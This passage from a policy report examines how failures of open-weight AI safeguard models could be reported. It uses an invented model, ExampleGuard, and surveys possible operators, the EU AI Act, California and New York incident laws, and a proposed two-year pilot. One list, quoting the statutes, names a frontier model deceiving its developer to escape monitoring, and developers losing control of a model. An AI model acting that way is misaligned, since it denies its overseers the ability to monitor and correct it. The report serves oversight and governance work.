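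Li and colleagues also warn that fixes spread less easily than faults. An update can fix applications that import a shared library, but the fault remains in applications whose developers copied faulty example code, such as the Llama Guard 2 example that MarktHart reported.

A maintainer should therefore record separately whether a fix exists and whether the reporter has installed it. ExampleGuard's staff could mark the Brazilian case "fixed in release 1.3" once the tests pass, but keep the case open until the third party has published a new compressed copy and the forum has rerun its 20 messages on that copy.

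## Who should run the system and what the law requires

ExampleGuard's maintainer has so far made every decision about the Brazilian report, including whether it was valid, how serious the failure was and what to publish. A less careful maintainer could have filed it as a disagreement about the policy and told nobody. Someone else could run the reporting system instead.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, define such a system by three parts. People report particular experiences with an AI system, the operator combines the reports over time to learn how the AI system behaves, and the operator acts on certain findings. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no mainstream reporting system for AI that has all three. The issue trackers and discussion pages described earlier mostly have only the first.

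The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Outside researchers have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing them together. This may understate the complaints' effect, since the bureau says they inform its supervision of banks.

The staff of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, look for reactions that people report unusually often. Doctors were the first to notice cases of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination, but only an analysis of VAERS reports established that the added risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that dividing the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner. Dividing failure reports by language could likewise reveal a weakness like ExampleGuard's.

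### Three possible operators

The main reason to have a maintainer run the system is that it can correct the weights. Developers of most AI products also know the most about how people use them, but the maintainer of an open-weight model largely lacks this advantage because it can't see the messages its model screens. A maintainer also has a conflict of interest. It might define reportable failures so narrowly that few qualify, or withhold the results. Few customers would trust its comparison of its own model with a rival's.

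Deployers have the messages, the logs and the exposure figures. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing medical notes. The hospital cannot change the tool, but it can advise its clinicians and send its findings to the tool's maker. Deployers of open-weight models can also change the threshold, fine-tune the model or replace it. A group of deployers could compare several models on the same messages. But members who fear lawsuits might not share their worst failures with the group, and large companies that work mostly in English might decide what it studies.

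An independent body, such as a non-profit, a university or a government agency, could compare rival models more credibly. But it normally has little information beyond the reports and can't repair the product, and publicity may not force a repair. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. The reports suggested that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos and that people who didn't speak English had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

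Open weights remove part of this disadvantage, because an independent body can download the model and reproduce a failure without the maintainer's permission. Funding is a harder problem. Foundations pay for many outside audits, and Dai and colleagues point out that many auditors shut down. One example is UberCheats, a browser extension that checked whether Uber had underpaid its drivers.

| | Maintainer | Group of deployers | Independent body |
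|---|---|---|---|
| Access to fixes | Can release a new version | Can change their own copies and settings | Has to persuade others |
| Knowledge of real use | Little | Detailed, for members' own services | Only what others share |
| Conflict of interest | Failures hurt its reputation | Failures may expose members to lawsuits | Depends on who pays |
| Cost | May already have the staff | Members share it, but must label messages | Needs new staff and steady funding |
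| Comparing rival models | Possible, but not credible | Possible on members' messages | Possible and most credible |

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. The true share is probably higher than 5%, because faults that companies find and fix quietly never appear in the news.

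In the same study, researchers rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the monitoring rules in the EU's AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others. This comparison is partly circular, because they treated how an incident was detected as evidence of whether monitoring existed. It therefore gives little reason to prefer that the maintainer run the system.

An independent body seems the best choice to receive reports, reproduce failures and publish comparisons. It would still need maintainers to repair the weights and deployers to supply message totals and samples, and neither group currently has to cooperate.

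### Why drug companies have to report

In the United States, reporting a suspected drug reaction is voluntary for doctors and patients but mandatory for the company that holds the drug's approval. Even before anyone contacts it, the company must have written procedures for receiving and assessing reports. It must also review safety information from any source and keep the records for ten years.

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep these records or file these reports, and the company then has to stop selling the drug. European regulators can similarly change, suspend or revoke a medicine's authorisation. Companies therefore have a financial reason to report problems with their products.

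ExampleGuard's maintainer needed nobody's approval to publish the weights, so there is no approval for a regulator to withdraw. The maintainer earns nothing from downloads, so it would lose little income if they stopped. It has no general duty to collect, assess or forward reports, and no authority is set up to receive them. Only two parts of the drug system have even a rough equivalent: most models have an identifiable publisher, and a hosting site can take down a model's page, though not the copies people already have.

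Some existing powers might still apply. Gailmard and colleagues note that American agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unsafe or deceptive technologies, including those that use AI. If a company sold a service based on ExampleGuard and promised reliable results in Portuguese while knowing about the weakness, the commission might consider that deceptive. Such a case would punish the false promise, but it would not produce ongoing reports of failures.

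### European law in December 2026

The AI Act imposes its main reporting duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to assess job applicants or borrowers. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems after release. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights.

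The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them. National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems. For systems embedded in other products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter of the Act from the requirements for high-risk systems, so providers should check the amending regulation before assuming that their reporting duties have moved to the same dates.

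Even when all these rules apply, they will cover few failures of safeguard models. Screening readers' comments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so when the Portuguese newspaper's comment section let through an indirect message about suicide, Article 73 would not have required a report even if the writer had died. Detecting cheating in school exams is on the list. If a school built a cheating detector from an open safeguard model and it wrongly flagged a student, the error might be reportable as a violation of the student's rights, probably by the school as the provider of the finished system. Failing to detect a cheater would not be a serious incident.

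Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates training calculations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. If ExampleGuard has 4 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens, its training took about

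6 × (4 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^23

calculations, or about a fortieth of the threshold. A model that does nothing but label content may not count as general-purpose either.

A voluntary code of practice describes how providers of systemic-risk models can meet these duties, and its Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Mengesha and colleagues observe that neither the code nor Article 72 specifies how providers should analyse the data they collect. They add that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. An official who receives a report in Lisbon might therefore never learn of a similar one in Warsaw.

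The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering ordinary misses. It requires online services, apart from small ones, to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year. These figures describe a whole service, so they may not help a maintainer find out which version of its model failed, or in which language.

Since December 2, 2026, the amended AI Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or sexual images of children, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban gives companies that use a safeguard model to stop their image generators from producing such pictures a new reason to look for the safeguard's failures, though it does not itself require them to report those failures.

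### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" involving one of their frontier models within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

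The term "critical safety incident" covers four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

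A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing something specific, such as giving expert help with a chemical weapon. A safeguard model's failure to flag a message from one student in distress is far outside this definition.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold and essentially the same four categories. The governor signed the original law on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Under the amendment, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or know enough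 to reasonably believe so. Large developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Is an ordinary miss reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Usually 15 days | No. The model must be part of a high-risk system, and the failure must lead to a serious incident |
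| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | No |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |

Under the American laws, a frontier developer does not have to report every model's failures. If OpenAI learned that gpt-oss-safeguard had missed a threat, the laws would apply only if gpt-oss-safeguard were itself a frontier model or the miss had contributed to an incident involving one. Small models are not automatically exempt, because both laws add the calculations used to train the original model to those used for fine-tuning. A safeguard model fine-tuned from a frontier model might therefore pass the threshold.

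A miss could also become part of someone else's report. Suppose a safeguard model lets through a request for help with a chemical weapon, a frontier chatbot answers it, and 60 people are injured as a result. The chatbot's developer would have to report the incident, and would probably mention the miss. The safeguard model's maintainer would have no duty to report unless it had also developed the chatbot.

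Members of the public can send reports in both states, but only about critical safety incidents. The offices must review reports from frontier developers but "may review" those from the public. California also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their less powerful general-purpose models.

When someone unconnected with the developer has modified a frontier model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to a statement that accompanied the New York governor's signature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the statement, but the amendment's text has no such provision. A reporting system for open-weight safeguard models should adopt the idea, because a maintainer may not know what a third party did to its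 weights.

Both states also require frontier developers to publish each model's supported languages and a way for people to contact the developer. Maintainers of safeguard models could voluntarily publish the same information with almost no effort.

Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York that required reports of AI incidents as of May 2026. On that evidence, no AI incident law required the Brazilian forum or ExampleGuard's maintainer to report the student's case.

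### A narrow duty and a broad invitation

Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems. They recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting anyone report other problems voluntarily. The table sorts the 11 systems by whether reporting is mandatory.

| Reporting rule | Systems |
|---|---|
| Compulsory for some, voluntary for others | FAERS, MedWatch, VAERS, and a federal system for cyberattacks that is still in preparation |
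| Compulsory | Near mid-air collisions, vehicle defects, and data breaches in California |
| Voluntary | Aviation Safety Reporting System, CERT Coordination Center for software flaws, Vaccine Safety Datalink, AI Incident Database |

The comparison covers fewer independent cases than it seems to. MedWatch reports go into the FAERS database, and the Vaccine Safety Datalink analyses health records instead of collecting reports. The table is good evidence that mixed systems are practical, but it does not show whether they find more problems than other kinds of system.

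One argument for a narrow reporting duty is that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. An agency can start with a few clearly defined events and add more as it gains experience. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric identifiers.

One objection to requiring reports only of serious, undocumented failures is that early warnings often look trivial. In the invented October data for ExampleGuard, only two of the 20 reproduced failures were both serious and undocumented. The other 18 would have been left to voluntary reporting, and volunteers tend to report minor problems least often. The requirement would also have excluded the Portuguese newspaper's incomplete but useful report.

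Drug law also requires companies to submit their less urgent reports, but on a slower schedule. A maintainer could similarly report serious, undocumented failures immediately and publish a quarterly count of all confirmed failures by version, language and category. The count would take little extra work if staff already code each report.

A second objection is that legal duties might discourage people from releasing free safety tools. Handling 120 reports took ExampleGuard's staff about 80 hours. A company could spare that time, but a university team might not be able to, and might instead keep its model private or publish it without contact details. If the duty begins when a developer discovers a problem, maintainers also have a reason not to look for problems. There is no direct evidence of how maintainers would react, but the risk is plausible because they have no income from the model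 to pay for compliance.

Lawmakers could limit this risk by exempting small maintainers. California and New York already reserve their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and New York exempts academic research at accredited universities. A small maintainer of a safeguard model might only have to publish a contact address and pass serious reports to an independent body.

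Gailmard and colleagues would place the compulsory duty on the main AI developers because they know most about how their systems behave. With open weights, the deployer is more likely than the developer to know about a failure. A better rule for safeguard models would require large deployers to report serious incidents and large maintainers to investigate the reports they receive. This rule would need the protections for reporters described earlier, or deployers might stop looking for misses.

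### A proposal for the smallest workable system

A voluntary pilot could begin without a new law. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the researchers who compared the 11 systems, argues that reporting systems don't necessarily need huge budgets or new agencies and can grow in stages. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, is a useful precedent. The US Defense Department's research agency helped Carnegie Mellon University set it up after a self-spreading program disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, and it still operates today.

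The following design, including its figures, is a proposal. A university or non-profit would run the pilot for two years. It would cover five open-weight safeguard models, three languages (English, Spanish and Portuguese) and two subjects (suicide and credible threats). ROOST's Model Community could help recruit deployers.

| Role | Posts | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | Answers reporters, checks completeness and links related reports |
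| Engineer | 1 | Reproduces failures and runs the same tests on all five models |
| Analyst | 0.5 | Combines reports with deployers' message totals and publishes the results |
| Language specialists | 0.5 in total | Judge disputed labels in Spanish and Portuguese |

At ExampleGuard's average of 40 minutes per report, 150 reports a month would take 100 hours. The coordinator and engineer would together have about 320 working hours a month, leaving time to compare models and write notices. If each full-time post costs $150,000 a year and the pilot spends another $100,000 on computing, legal advice and secure storage, the total is $550,000 a year. By comparison, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

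Large maintainers and deployers could share the cost. New York will charge large frontier developers for the office that administers the RAISE Act, so the office won't have to rely on donations. A voluntary pilot can't impose a charge, but it could ask contributors to commit funding for both years in advance, so that nobody can withdraw it after an embarrassing result. No contributor should provide more than a quarter of the budget or have any say over which findings the pilot publishes.

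The work would follow five steps:

1. A deployer, moderator or researcher sends a report, and the coordinator replies within two working days.
2. The engineer tries to reproduce the failure on the reported file and on the original weights.
3. The pilot sends the result to the reporter, the maintainer and anyone who publishes an affected copy.
4. Each month, the analyst groups the reports by weakness and compares them with samples and message totals from registered deployers.
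5. If the engineer reproduces a serious failure, or three unrelated deployers report the same weakness, the pilot tests all five models for it. It then publishes a notice with the maintainers' responses, or holds back details that would help attackers.

The fifth step includes a commitment to act, which most existing channels lack. The pilot could not force a maintainer to repair anything, but it could say publicly if the maintainer did not respond. Registered deployers could also switch to a model that passed the test.

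The number of reports would be a poor measure of success, because it could rise after a news story or fall after a good repair. The pilot should set targets such as these in advance:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Serious reports that receive a result within 15 days | 90% |
| Known failures, submitted by volunteers as a test, that staff reproduce | 18 of 20 |
| Confirmed serious weaknesses with a fix or a tested temporary measure within 90 days | 75% |
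| Registered deployers that have acted on a serious notice after 30 days | 80% |
| Reports that come from small services or volunteer moderators | At least one third |

The operator should also compare the reports with the misses that registered deployers find in their random samples. If the samples keep revealing common weaknesses that nobody has reported, the pilot should spend more on sampling and less on processing reports. If staff confirm weaknesses promptly but maintainers do not respond to most of them, lawmakers would have evidence that a voluntary system is not enough.
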